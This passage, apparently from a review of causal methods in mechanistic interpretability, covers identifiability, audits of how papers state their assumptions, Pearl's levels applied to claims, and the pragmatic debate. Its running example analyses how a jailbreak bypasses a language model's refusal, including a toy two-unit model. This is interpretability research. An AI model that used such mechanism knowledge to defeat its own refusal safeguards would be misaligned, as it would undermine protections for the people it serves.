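Several candidates may survive, but they all make the same predictions for every permitted intervention within the limit. If the true model was on the original list, those predictions are also correct. This is a useful middle position on identifiability, because the researcher gets a guarantee about a stated range of interventions without finding a unique explanation.

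Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink varied with the size of the digit. After training on 60,000 examples, the networks made no errors on held-out images. But on images edited so that one digit was different, their answers differed from shape-based labels in 26% of cases, exactly as often as hue-based labels would. The held-out images could not have revealed this, because shape and hue always went together in them. The procedure took an average of 13.6 interventions per image to establish what a network was responding to.

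The guarantee fails if the true model isn't on the list of candidates. Some of the networks bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, and the procedure could then certify wrong predictions without any sign of error. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random showed that 69% of these certificates were wrong. Such checks are therefore worth making, although they missed nearly a third of the bad certificates.

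### Assumptions that papers leave out

Every conclusion from a passed test depends on assumptions of this kind, and readers can judge those assumptions only if the researchers state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers on neural networks should state their assumptions whenever they make causal claims, as economics papers commonly do. They checked ten papers, which they picked to cover the main methods and several prominent results, and one person read and coded them all.

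None of the ten papers had a section setting out the assumptions needed to identify its claim. Six discussed some of these assumptions and four discussed none. No paper ran a test that could have shown an assumption to be false, though three examined how sensitive their results were. Five papers used a good score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, in place of an argument that the proposed mechanism is the cause. Three more did this in part. The only two that kept the score separate from the causal argument were critiques of existing methods.

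In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Lin and Liu report as a robust finding that none of the papers had a dedicated section on assumptions, but this adds little because an abstract doesn't reveal which sections a paper contains. They also found that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers gave a score in place of an argument, depending on how they settled disagreements between the coders.

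The coders disagreed often. Their agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The smaller audit is therefore the better evidence on disclosure. It shows that prominent papers omit their assumptions, but it does not measure how often papers in general do.

The most useful part of the paper may be its list of what each method takes for granted:

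| Method | Assumptions that Lin and Liu list |
|---|---|
| Activation patching | The chosen components cover all the causal routes; patching doesn't switch on dormant routes; the measured quantity reflects the behaviour of interest |
| Sparse autoencoders | The learned directions are the network's own and not an arbitrary alternative; they don't split into simpler ones; each stands for one concept; together they include everything that matters causally |
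| Causal abstraction | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention; the search finds real alignments and not accidents of optimisation |
| Probing with ablation | The information sits in a few neurons or a small subspace; the ablation removes all of it; the change in behaviour reflects the concept under study |

Several of these have failed in practice. Patching one direction can activate a dormant unit, and a flexible search can find alignments in networks with random weights. Patrick Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that about a third of the directions in a larger sparse autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. If the directions were the network's basic units, the directions found should depend less on the autoencoder's size.

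An interchange test measures whether the match between network and algorithm holds under intervention, so including that match among the assumptions comes close to assuming the conclusion. It is an assumption only when researchers extend it to interventions they haven't tried.

Lin and Liu want authors to number their assumptions, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if it failed. They expect the objection that sections listing assumptions could become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers check for this. The requirement to test an assumption seems more valuable than the list itself, because a list is easy to copy.

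### Matching claims to Pearl's levels

Some conclusions go wrong because they rest on the wrong kind of evidence, even if the assumptions hold. Another *Position* paper, by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), uses Pearl's three levels to sort claims about language models by the evidence they need. Its running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to comply anyway.

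| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at some layer predict refusal? | Researchers can read refusal off this layer | Whether the layer helps to produce refusal |
| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | The edit changes refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the edit works on new jailbreaks |
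| Counterfactual | On one prompt where a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have caused a refusal? | The change would have caused a refusal in that run | Whether the same is true of other prompts |

They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, the wording allowed a stronger reading than the method supports. For example, a paper might use a probe and then state that the model "encodes" a concept. The share falls to 47% if one excuses phrases that may be convention. It averaged 64% in papers on circuits and 35% in applied papers.

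Language models did the coding behind these figures, and people checked only part of it. The coding also treated "may encode" the same as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the wording, not whether the findings are wrong.

The scheme also places the phrase "the circuit" at the counterfactual level because the phrase implies that there is only one. But uniqueness is a matter of identifiability, and knowing what would have happened in a particular run doesn't establish it. In the network with two As and two Bs, researchers can know the result of every edit on every input and still have four smallest circuits to choose from. Joshi and colleagues separate identifiability from the counterfactual level elsewhere in the paper. They are similarly inconsistent about causal scrubbing, which they place at the counterfactual level in the coding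 scheme but among interventional methods in another passage. The interventional classification seems right, since the result of scrubbing is an average over many altered runs.

### Which counterfactuals a rerun can settle

Anyone who has a language model's weights can run the same prompt again with a different activation. This seems to conflict with Joshi and colleagues' view that counterfactual claims about language models remain "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision, meaning examples in which someone has deliberately varied the relevant concept.

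In their example, a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the question is what it would have produced if the activations at layer 5 had been those from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that activation patching carries out only the second of Pearl's three steps, the action, and lacks the structural model that the first and third steps need.

But a network's code and weights are its structural model, so rerunning the same prompt with the edited activation and any random draws held fixed completes all three steps. If the second run produces "Rome", the model would have produced "Rome" in the first run had the activation been edited. Checking whether a component was necessary in one run, which they also say patching can't do, is just as easy once the researcher has specified the replacement value. Estimating the average effect over all the prompts that users might write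 is harder.

Their warning applies much more strongly to counterfactuals about human concepts. One example is whether a jailbroken model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. In an invented model, two units, H₁ and H₂, are both 2 on ordinary harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. The model refuses if H₁ + 2H₂ is greater than 3. On the jailbreak, both units are 0, so the model complies.

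Setting H₁ to 2 gives a total of 2, and the model still complies. Setting H₂ to 2 gives 4, and it refuses. Setting both to 2 gives 6, and it refuses. All three results are exact, but they are answers to different questions, and the original question doesn't specify which unit stands for "recognised as harmful". Ordinary prompts can't settle this, because the two units always agree on them, just as X₁ and X₂ did in the puzzle.

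Controlled examples could help distinguish H₁ from H₂. For instance, a prompt asking how to kill a frozen computer program sounds violent but is harmless. If H₁ is 2 on such prompts and H₂ is 0, then H₁ responds to alarming words and H₂ is the better candidate for recognising harm. Even then, another unit might fit the concept equally well on every example tested so far.

### When success on a task is enough

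One response is to stop looking for the uniquely correct explanation. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers should pick measurable tasks where success would be progress towards their real goal, and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. A company that needs to detect harmful requests can measure how many its detector catches, and may not care whether the detector reads H₁ or H₂.

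This approach avoids relying on measures that can be high without showing much about what the network has learned, such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations or how sensible its directions look to people. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi keep a more demanding aim, defining the field as the search for explanations that are causal, falsifiable, and about what is really in the model. A useful tool without such an explanation wouldn't meet that aim.

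Joshi and colleagues reply that the pragmatic approach also needs causal knowledge whenever someone relies on a result outside the original task. Success carries over only if the task has ruled out internal explanations that would succeed on it but fail later. In the puzzle, a detector that reads X₂ and one that reads X₃ both predict the output perfectly as long as the two inputs agree. On the input (1, 0), only the second still works, because X₃ lies on the route to the output.

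Similar failures have occurred in practice. Joshi and colleagues cite findings that probes built on sparse autoencoders lose accuracy when the kind of text changes, and that edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rewords the prompt.

How much a researcher has to identify depends on what the finding will be used for. Joshi and colleagues suggest that sorting inputs into two classes needs only a representation in which a linear boundary still separates them. Steering a model may require finding the right subspace, but not knowing what each direction in it means. Changing one fact requires isolating the individual element that carries it. A researcher who only wants to sort inputs can therefore ignore many ambiguities that would make an edit fail.

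The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A pragmatist who tests a detector on varied and deliberately difficult inputs eliminates rival explanations too, and Joshi and colleagues accept that such testing partly addresses reliability. They claim that causal analysis can also let researchers predict, before a method is deployed, which changes will break it, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their framework by making such predictions.
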